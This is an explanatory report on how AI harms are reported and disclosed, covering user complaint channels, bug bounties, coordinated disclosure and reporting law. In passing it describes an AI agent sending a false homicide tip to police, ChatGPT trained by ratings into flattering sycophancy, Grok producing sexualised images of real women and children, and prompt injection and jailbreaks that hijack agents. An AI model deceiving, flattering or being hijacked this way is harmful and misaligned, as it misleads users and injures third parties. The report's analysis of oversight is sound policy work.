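Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less technical detail than it otherwise would have. Within days, the State Department and the Philadelphia police had confirmed their involvement. Leaving out the names therefore did little to hide who was involved, and the missing detail may have made it harder for other developers to look for the same behaviour.

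The report still contains a lesson that any developer could use immediately. A list of forbidden actions will be incomplete, so an agent working on live websites needs a list of permitted actions. The federal guidance similarly recommends limiting agents' network access to an approved list of destinations where possible.

### Confidentiality and the people harmed

Critics object that confidentiality protects companies and leaves the people they harm worse off. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. A private channel could make this worse, because every large developer might know of a danger while the families using their chatbots did not.

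ASRS offers a partial answer, because it does not keep serious harm confidential. Accidents get no protection, and federal investigators publish their findings about them. Passengers can also still sue an airline. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's written account of what went wrong while leaving the conversation logs and the developer's test results available to courts.

That answer works less well for AI because the harm is often harder to recognise than a plane crash. The Philadelphia police had a false tip in a spam folder and could not tell that an AI model had written it. People who don't know that an AI system harmed them cannot sue, complain or ask for the logs, even if they have the legal right to do so.

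Any promise of confidentiality should therefore depend on the developer first telling the people affected. Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can do this and still keep details confidential, since the company told the agencies directly and kept their names out of its public report. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials then met the company's representatives, so they could at least question the company. The federal practice of coordinating with affected parties also supports this condition, but it is voluntary, and a developer that skips it loses nothing under the guidance.

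Companies could also abuse a waiver designed for individuals. A pilot makes few serious mistakes in a career, but a developer whose chatbot answers a billion questions a day could report a known fault every week and claim protection each time. The FAA's conditions suggest a limit. A developer could be protected the first time it reports that its chatbot's advice stacks insulin doses, but lose that protection if it leaves the fault in place and another child is hurt.

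## The case for giving users and affected people a way to report harm

A developer can warn the families its chatbot has harmed only if it learns of the harm, and the families often know first. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for collecting reports from people who use an AI system or live with its decisions, because they notice failures the developer did not know to look for and because they ought to have a real say in how others evaluate the system.

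One bad experience does not prove that a system is faulty. Dai and colleagues therefore want an organisation to collect reports about one particular system, look for patterns and act on any it finds. That organisation could be the developer, a hospital using an AI note-taker, or an outside body such as a charity. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Some supporters add that people who report harm are owed an answer. The father in the insulin example wants to know whether the chatbot still gives the same advice, which he cannot learn from a quarterly statistic.

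### What people notice and monitors miss

The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study used Microsoft's records of hundreds of thousands of incidents in its generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Reports from people were also less often false alarms than those from monitors (6.6% compared with 11.0%).

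This is weaker support for user reporting than it looks, because the "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents were probably not harmful answers. In a smaller sample of severe incidents, 85.5% were failed deployments or poor performance, such as slow responses, and 14.5% involved bad output. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from other kinds of software, so the monitors may have improved since.

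The study also counts only incidents that a person or a monitor detected. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and nobody noticed, the conversation is not in the data. The finding shows that people caught many incidents that monitors missed, but we can't use it to estimate what share of harmful answers users report.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which ordinary users investigated a system together. Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but users noticed that it tended to keep white faces in the picture and crop out Black ones. They posted test images to check one another's findings. In another case, a company spent months removing race and gender bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

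Shen and colleagues suggest that expert testers, besides overlooking unplanned uses, may lack the background to recognise a result as harmful. But the main cases the paper discusses became well known, so these cases show what harms users can find, not how often users find them.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better form would help. They asked 45 students to look for harmful results from an image generator and received 164 reports. Students had to describe what they saw, explain whom it could harm and say what a corrected image would look like. About three-quarters of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until he compared them with those of "Indian people", which he found to be of much higher quality.

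Ten professionals who evaluate generative AI found the reports useful enough to act on. But they were reviewing a prototype, and the study did not track whether anyone changed a model. The students also had a 10-minute introduction to AI bias and 40 minutes to search, which a parent reporting harm would not have.

### Where a complaint goes

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer, report harmful content or appeal against a restriction, but people who have never used the chatbot need a separate way to report harm.

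| Channel | What it records | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in the chat window | Thumbs up or down, sometimes with a reason and the conversation | Mostly software that totals the ratings; product staff read some |
| Harmful-content report | The content, the type of harm and the user's explanation | Safety reviewers, often after software has sorted the reports |
| Appeal | The decision the user disputes, such as a ban, and the user's reasons | Moderation staff, sometimes after an automated check |
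| Route for non-users | A link or description, the harm, and contact details | Legal, privacy or safety staff |

A rating is easy to give but provides the developer with little information. The father might press thumbs up because the dosing answer was quick and clear, then discover the mistake an hour later. If he presses thumbs down, the developer may not be able to tell whether the dose was dangerous or the answer was just dull. A harmful-content report takes longer to write but gives a reviewer something to investigate.

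*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Among the rest, the forms always had options for problems such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content. Procedures for reporting legal problems usually took more time and effort. Some products had no way to give feedback in their mobile version.

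They also watched 13 eBay users try to report problems with a prototype. To report serious harm, some skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and searched the menus for a "report" option, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. The group is small, but telling the chatbot is a worrying habit, because a user who types "that dose was dangerous" into the chat may get an apology and assume that the company now knows.

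Frik and colleagues took their published screenshots in March 2025, and the products may have changed since. The main chatbots all have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or something similar, but their other ways to report harm differ. The last column below comes from Sidhu and colleagues, who checked whether each developer's public safety framework mentions a channel for reports.

| Chatbot | Main route for serious complaints | Channel mentioned in safety framework |
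|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Web form for reporting content | Yes |
| Claude | Email address for user safety | Yes |
| Copilot | Web form for reporting a concern | Yes |
| Gemini | Separate form for legal complaints | No |
| Grok | Report option on posts, when the content appears on X | No |

Because the frameworks concentrate on severe risks, a product may have a reporting channel even if the entry in the last column is "no". Reports may also go unanswered where the entry is "yes".

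### What the law guarantees

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to guaranteeing that people who file a report get an answer. Companies that store content for users must let anyone, including people without an account, notify them of illegal content. They must confirm receipt, decide on the notice and tell the sender the outcome. If they remove a post or suspend an account, they must give the affected user a statement of reasons.

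Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also let either side complain about the decision for at least six months, free of charge. They may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, although its decision is not binding. This gives the complainant some of what Bovens required of a forum, because the platform has to explain itself and someone else can judge the explanation.

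The Act was written for content that users post, so it fits chatbots badly. It covers an AI-generated image that someone posts on a social network. It is much less clear whether it covers an answer in a private chat, and a wrong insulin dose would probably not be illegal content anyway. Article 85 of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, since anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But the father would have to identify a breach of the AI Act, not just a bad answer.

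Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. The requirement covers only intimate images, including realistic ones made with AI. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply.

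The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. A platform facing a doubtful request therefore has good reason to delete the image before checking the claim, which helps victims but also people who file false requests.

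### Twenty real reports in 120

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them cause harm. Users report 2% of the harmful ones, or 20. Another 100 people report conversations that did no harm, perhaps because they disliked a correct answer. The developer receives 120 reports, and only one in six is about a conversation that caused harm.

At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need 20 hours to read all the reports. They would find one real case per hour, which is worthwhile if the cases are as serious as a child's overdose. The developer might instead use software that correctly classifies 90% of both real and mistaken reports. It would pass on 18 real reports and 10 mistaken ones, which the reviewer could read in under five hours. But it would discard two real reports, and if 2% of harmful conversations are reported, each real report represents about 50 of them.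 A sensible compromise is to use software to decide which reports staff read first, but still have staff read every report that alleges serious harm.

The other 980 harmful conversations produce no report, though the developer can find some of them by searching for conversations like the confirmed ones.

As with pilots' reports to NASA, raw totals are poor evidence of whether a system is getting safer:

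| What changes | Real reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Harm doubles | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| A clearer button doubles the share of harm reported | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| The button moves into a menu and that share halves | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The second and third rows look identical, although one describes a more dangerous chatbot and the other a better form. In the last row, the developer could announce an 8% fall in reports even though nothing has become safer. A monthly total of 120 would typically vary by about 11 either way by chance, so a rise of 20 might go unnoticed even if harm had doubled. A rise in confirmed reports from 20 to 40 would be much harder to miss. Developers should therefore publish confirmed reports alongside the total and say when they changed the form.

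Who reports incidents also matters. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that four named people had filed half of the reports in the AI Incident Database. A count from such a small group reflects what those people read and care about.

Report counts can still be useful when some groups report more often than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, showed how to compare groups without knowing exactly how often people report. Suppose people writing in a second language are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful conversation as the average user, their rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they file at most half as many, perhaps because the form is in English, their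 rate of harm is at least 3.5 times the average.

The method depends on that assumption about reporting, which nobody can confirm from the reports alone. The developer could check it by searching its logs for a known fault and counting how many of the affected users in each group had complained.

### Ratings that made a chatbot worse

In April 2025, user ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believed that this change and others together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, and noted that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

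OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests looked good.

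Users' complaints helped expose this fault, which their ratings had helped cause. A person who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant may give the response a thumbs up, while someone who sees the chatbot encourage a friend to stop taking medication can describe the danger. Ratings are useful for learning what people like, but a developer that treats them as a measure of safety may train its model to please people who are being harmed.

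Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was also unusually easy to catch, because it affected nearly everyone and people could make funny or alarming posts about it. They want an organised reporting channel mainly because news of a chatbot stacking insulin doses for a few hundred families would be far less likely to spread on social media.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

The Grok case involved harm to people who had not asked the chatbot for anything. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared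 to show children.

Those figures work out at roughly 190 images a minute. A woman could report one post, but by the time a reviewer had removed it, someone might have made several more. The person who requested the picture would probably have rated it highly. Only the woman in the photograph had a reason to report it, and she might never have used Grok.

Complaints did reach regulators. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to send image requests to the Grok account. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

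Victims, journalists and governments were all objecting at once, so it is hard to say whose complaints led X to act. The Take It Down Act, with its 48-hour deadline for removing images, would have been of limited help. The deadline did not yet apply to platforms, and many of the bikini pictures would not have met the Act's definition of an intimate image, which broadly requires nudity or sexual activity. Even where the Act applies, it only provides for removing particular images, and the women needed X to recognise that hundreds of similar complaints came from one fault and change the feature.

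### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system found the account and human reviewers then examined it, but they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting police. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the authorities.

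In this case, the monitor worked and people read what it found, but the rule for deciding what to do next failed. The case is sometimes grouped with failures to listen to users, although no user report was involved. A better complaint form could have made a difference only if someone close to the attacker had seen the conversations and reported them.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, method and timing of an attack in a chat. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account to police. After the shooting, the company also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account. It promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct contact for Canadian police.

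CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argued that such promises should be made legal duties because they fall short of a concrete plan. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over the lack of a warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's announcement, reports that the company made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't judge whether the new referral threshold is better without knowing how many referrals were mistaken and how many dangerous users the company missed.

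### When a million reports help nobody

The largest test of high-volume reporting concerns child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report apparent abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. These reports come mostly from companies, but NCMEC has to sort them just as a developer would have to sort complaints from users.

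NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because companies had begun to combine related reports, and NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, as more people used its products and uploaded images to them. Neither change shows how much the amount of abuse changed.

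Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI went from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Amazon sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in data it had collected for training AI. Amazon was right to remove the images, but NCMEC said it could not act on the reports because Amazon had not provided details of where the images came from. Without those details, the police could not use the reports to find a child or an offender.

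A report is much more useful if it identifies the account, the time and the likely location. It also helps to state whether an employee has looked at the file, since US police may otherwise need a warrant to open it. For chatbot complaints, the equivalent details are the model version, the date, the relevant part of the conversation and whether someone was hurt.

### The privacy objection

Reviewers need to read a conversation to judge a complaint about it, and it may contain private details, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data threatens privacy even when companies remove names, because attackers can sometimes still identify users. Keeping less data reduces that risk but makes it harder to trace what went wrong.

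The objection is much stronger against automatic scanning than against user reports. In the funnel example, users choose to send 120 conversations. If a monitor scans all 100 million and wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff may read roughly 10,000 harmless conversations without the users' consent. The monitor might also catch many of the 980 harmful conversations that nobody reported. Scanning may be worthwhile for detecting threats to life, but it is hard to justify for finding rude or mediocre answers.

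Mistakes do more harm when a company refers users to the police. Someone who confides violent thoughts because they want to resist them could get a visit from armed officers, and others might stop asking for help if they heard about it. O'Leary acknowledged this conflict between users' privacy and public safety. OpenAI's use of mental health experts in difficult cases is a reasonable response, but outsiders would need figures on mistaken referrals to know whether it works.

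User reports also need privacy limits. The father's complaint contains his daughter's medical history, which she did not agree to share. Frik and colleagues found that some products showed a privacy notice on the web but not on mobile, so he might not realise what he is sending if he complains from his phone. A developer could let him choose which messages to include, use them only to investigate the complaint unless he agrees to more, and delete them after a fixed period.

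It is hard to reply to people who report anonymously, but some victims will not come forward if they have to give a name. As an exception, the Digital Services Act lets people report child sexual abuse material without providing a name or email address.

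## The case for handling AI flaws like software bugs

Some researchers want AI developers to copy how software companies handle bug reports from outsiders. For decades, these companies have taken reports from people who have reproduced a fault and can say what triggers it. A user, such as a father reporting that a chatbot's advice hurt his daughter, usually can't identify the trigger.

The usual arrangement is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. For a security flaw in ordinary software, it works roughly like this:

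1. **Private report.** The finder tells the company which version is affected, how to trigger the flaw and what damage it could do.
2. **Acknowledgement.** OpenAI (2025) aims to reply within three business days, for example.
3. **Triage.** Engineers reproduce the flaw and decide how serious it is.
4. **Deadline.** The finder keeps the details secret for a set period, often 90 days, and may then publish even if the company has done nothing.
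5. **Fix.** The company repairs the software.
6. **Public identifier.** The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.
7. **Advisory.** The company announces which versions are affected and how to update them, and credits the finder.
8. **Reward.** Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports.

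If a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all the companies and agree with them on one publication date.

Researchers have already handled some AI flaws like software bugs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT could reveal text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

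### A standard form and a centre to pass it on

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for handling AI flaws like software bugs. It argues that developers' staff and contractors cannot find every important flaw, and that outsiders who find one often have nowhere suitable to report it. Some tell only one of the affected companies or post the flaw on social media. Others keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit or losing their account.

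The group proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every affected developer. The co-authors included staff of HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which charge fees to run bounty programmes, so their enthusiasm for bounties calls for some caution. However, developers could use the form and the centre without paying rewards.

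Applied to the insulin case, the form's main fields would look like this.

| Field | What the diabetes researcher might enter |
|---|---|
| Reporter and report number | Her name, or a pseudonym |
| Developer, system and version | The December version, reached through the pharmacy chain's app |
| Times and session number | When she saw the fault, and which conversations show it |
| Other software involved | The app and its version |
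| Description | The chatbot recommends a correction dose without asking about recent insulin, mostly when the prompt is short |
| Policy broken | The developer's promise that its chatbot asks for missing medical facts |
| Severity and prevalence | Possible death; 9 of 30 attempts |
| People affected | Children with diabetes and their parents |
| Status | Submitted, under investigation or resolved |

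Some reports need more information. If someone was hurt, the reporter records on the form when and where it happened, how bad the injury was, and how the reporter knows about it. If an attacker could exploit the flaw, the reporter describes the attacker's methods and the likely damage. To show that a flaw is common enough to matter, the researcher attaches examples, test data and a statistical argument.

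The prevalence field is the biggest change from an ordinary bug report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical faults in the company's websites and systems. It asks for the steps that reproduce a flaw but not how often those steps work, which would be pointless to ask about most software bugs.

### Where AI flaws differ

Most software bugs appear whenever someone repeats the same steps, but an AI fault may appear only some of the time. If it appears in 30% of attempts, an engineer who tries twice has about an even chance of missing it and might close a valid report.

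A repair is also harder to define for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but no single line makes a model skip a question about insulin. The developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, but each may make the fault rarer without removing it. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI could block the particular attack they had found, but the model would still contain the memorised data.

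One flaw can also affect several models, as the insulin fault did, and any app built on one of them might inherit it. Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. The proposed centre would take over that work. Researchers may not know which company to tell, because an app's maker does not have to say whose model it uses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recommends that app makers forward such reports or name the models they use.

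The last difference is that many companies do not count bad answers as security flaws at all. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The policies that did mention them treated them very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
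| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which probably over-represents failures that make good news stories.

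The companies' most common reasons for the exclusions were that nobody had shown a measurable security impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that the fault could not be reproduced consistently. In the companies' favour, Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct abusive text. This defence is fair when a user sets out to get something offensive, but it is a poor one for the insulin fault, because the father wanted a safe dose and the chatbot had offered to calculate it.

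### From 30% to 3%

Nine failures in 30 attempts could come from a true failure rate between about 17% and 48%. So suppose the developer runs the researcher's test 1,000 times and gets 300 unsafe doses. It then patches the chatbot, runs the test another 1,000 times and gets 30 unsafe doses.

This is a large improvement for families. If parents ask 20,000 such questions a month, the number of unsafe answers falls from about 6,000 to 600. But 600 is still far too many for the developer to announce that it has fixed the fault.

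The researcher could wrongly conclude that it had. If she repeats her original 30 attempts, her chance of seeing no failures is 0.97^30, or about 40%. The two sides need to agree on the size of the retest before either closes the report.

A patch that cuts a fault's rate from 30% to 3% prevents nine in ten accidental failures, but it only delays a determined attacker who can keep trying. Suppose the fault lets a hostile web page take control of an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. To have a better-than-even chance of success, an attacker needs two attempts before the patch and 23 after it, which may take only a few minutes with a script.

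OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, and it accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This fault would not have qualified even before the patch, although a page visited by 1,000 agents would have hijacked about 300 of them. A minimum rate keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but requiring a minimum number of successful attempts would do the same without excluding a fault this dangerous.

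For the insulin fault, the developer should publish something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Reduced, not fixed |
| Versions | December version affected; March version improved |
| Before the patch | 300 unsafe doses in 1,000 attempts (about 27–33%) |
| After the patch | 30 in 1,000 (about 2–4%) |
| Side effects | How often the chatbot now refuses safe questions |
| Advice to users | Do not take a correction dose from the chatbot without checking recent insulin |
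| Next test | Every new version |

The side effects belong there because a developer can reach 3% by making the chatbot refuse to discuss diabetes. The repeated tests matter because the fault may return in the next version.

The notice would also need an identifying number, and it probably wouldn't get one from the CVE system. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but it generally doesn't do so for faults on its own servers, and it excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The insulin fault falls into both categories. Without a shared number, a pharmacy chain that receives warnings from two developers may not realise they describe the same fault.

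### Four developers' programmes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own bounties. So does Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public bounty covers** | Security flaws; hijacked or harmful agents | Security flaws | Attacks on users' accounts and data through AI products | Security and privacy flaws, including leaks of training data |
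| **Jailbreaks** | Private programme for biology | Programme by application, focused on biology | Feedback button in the product | Feedback form for risky output |
| **Top reward** | $100,000 for security, before bonuses; $50,000 for biology | $35,000 for a jailbreak | $20,000, or $30,000 for an outstanding report | Depends on impact |
| **Safe harbour** | Security research that follows the rules | Good-faith research, as Anthropic judges it | Security research | Good-faith research, as Meta judges it |
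| **Published results** | CVE records for software it distributes | Results of a public jailbreak contest in 2025 | Total paid for AI flaws | Yearly totals for all products |

Each company would handle the insulin researcher's report differently. OpenAI might pay her, because its safety bounty considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Anthropic's public bounty, which excludes harmful content and hallucinations, would reject the report, but she could email it to a separate address. Google leaves such faults to the feedback tools in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, so her 30 documented attempts would go through the same channel as minor complaints about answers.

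Rewards follow the same priorities. OpenAI can pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The top reward in its safety bounty is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, an item on the news aggregator Briefly. The large payments for model behaviour are for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. In July, OpenAI doubled its reward for these to $50,000, but only for biological dangers (OpenAI, 2026).

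Google paid more than $430,000 for reports on AI products in about two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* (2025). Outsiders are therefore finding flaws that Google considers worth paying for, though the total doesn't indicate how many reports Google rejected or how long the repairs took.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for good-faith research or reporting. Researchers want one because testing a chatbot for dangerous answers can break the developer's terms of use, and perhaps laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law on digital locks for research into AI bias and similar problems, so researchers still depend largely on companies' promises.

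Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it judges good faith "in our sole determination". HackerOne argues that a company should not decide this alone. Under its template terms, a company and a researcher who disagree should look to common practice in the field, and the company cannot withdraw protection afterwards. HackerOne launched a version for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, relax some of their terms of use and support researchers if others sue them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

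The promise covers only the company's own systems. It also doesn't change what a bounty covers, so a developer could protect the insulin researcher from a lawsuit and still refuse to consider her report.

Deadlines are also one-sided. From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies and volunteer maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws it has found in their software, and 45 days for lesser ones (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic asks people who find flaws in its own systems to wait for its written notice before publishing, and its policy sets no date after which they may publish without it. That policy covers ordinary technical flaws, so Anthropic can't justify the missing deadline on the grounds that retraining a model can take longer than correcting code.

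### What happens to submitted reports

Evidence on how companies respond to AI flaw reports is thin. Piao and colleagues studied written policies, which can differ from practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let attackers run code, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which researchers reported the same weakness to several makers of commercial language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness by the time the research was published.

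A good study would follow a set of reports from submission to repair and record how many of them the companies accepted, how long each step took and how much the failure rate fell. Developers already hold most of this information, but none of the four appears to publish it for model behaviour.

A wider scope would bring in more reports, and developers already struggle with the volume they receive. GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that describe only a theoretical flaw. The test data in the Longpre form would serve the same purpose as a working demonstration for model behaviour, because software could rerun the researcher's questions before an employee reviewed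 the report.

### Publication and attackers

Companies worry that publishing a flaw will help attackers exploit it. This concern hardly applies to the insulin fault, but it is a strong reason to withhold a prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon.

Software developers can publish the details of a security flaw after repairing it, but that works less well for AI. A jailbreak may still succeed 3% of the time after the patch, may work on a competitor's model, and may work indefinitely on copies of a model that people have downloaded. For dangerous flaws, the developer should therefore have to publish, by the disclosure deadline, that the flaw exists, how serious it is and how far the patch reduced it. Only the affected developers and trusted testers could have access to the jailbreak prompts for as long as the prompts remain dangerous.

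Secrecy also protects less than it used to. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because when one AI model can find a software bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If the same becomes true of flaws in AI models, a developer that keeps a report secret for months may leave its users exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw. A coordination centre would carry its own risk, because its collection of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing. It could reduce that risk by deleting the most dangerous prompts once the affected developers had received them.

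OpenAI and Anthropic keep more about their private biology programmes secret than this reasoning requires. Both make participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even one the company has resolved. Withholding the prompts is sensible, but either company could publish how many universal jailbreaks outsiders found in a year and how long each one kept working, since neither figure would help anyone build a weapon.

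## The case for keeping reporting duties narrow

Most critics of reporting laws object to broad duties, which they expect to cost companies a lot and give officials little useful information. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warned that sweeping disclosure mandates can backfire and "just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful". He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific AI capabilities.

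Thierer was commenting on calls for a national incident database from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The Future Society would also leave some reporting voluntary. Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, suggested requiring reports of high-consequence events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies could choose whether to report near misses. He and Jeanmarie disagree mainly about what makes an event serious. Jeanmarie's list would cover the death of a child after a chatbot recommended too much insulin. Thierer's approach might not, because few people would call dosing advice a dangerous capability.

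In June 2026, OpenAI also asked for narrow rules in a blueprint for federal law, which Khan (2026) annotated provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company wants safety law to focus on the gravest risks and avoid unnecessary barriers for startups. Khan points out that this leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which drive most AI regulation. She considers the choice defensible, because the remaining risks include catastrophes, but also convenient for developers.

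NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports of suspected child sexual abuse images, which gives Thierer's warning some support. But a narrower duty would only have reduced the number of reports. A few required fields, such as where each image came from, might have made them useful.

### What existing law already covers

Companies already have to disclose some incidents under laws that were not written for AI. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) describes the main laws.

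| Existing law | What triggers it | What follows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A public company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | The company discloses the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days | Private companies, and incidents that don't involve cybersecurity or matter to investors |
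| Data-breach laws in all 50 states | A breach exposes certain types of personal information | The company notifies the people concerned and, in some cases, regulators | Harm that exposes no personal data |
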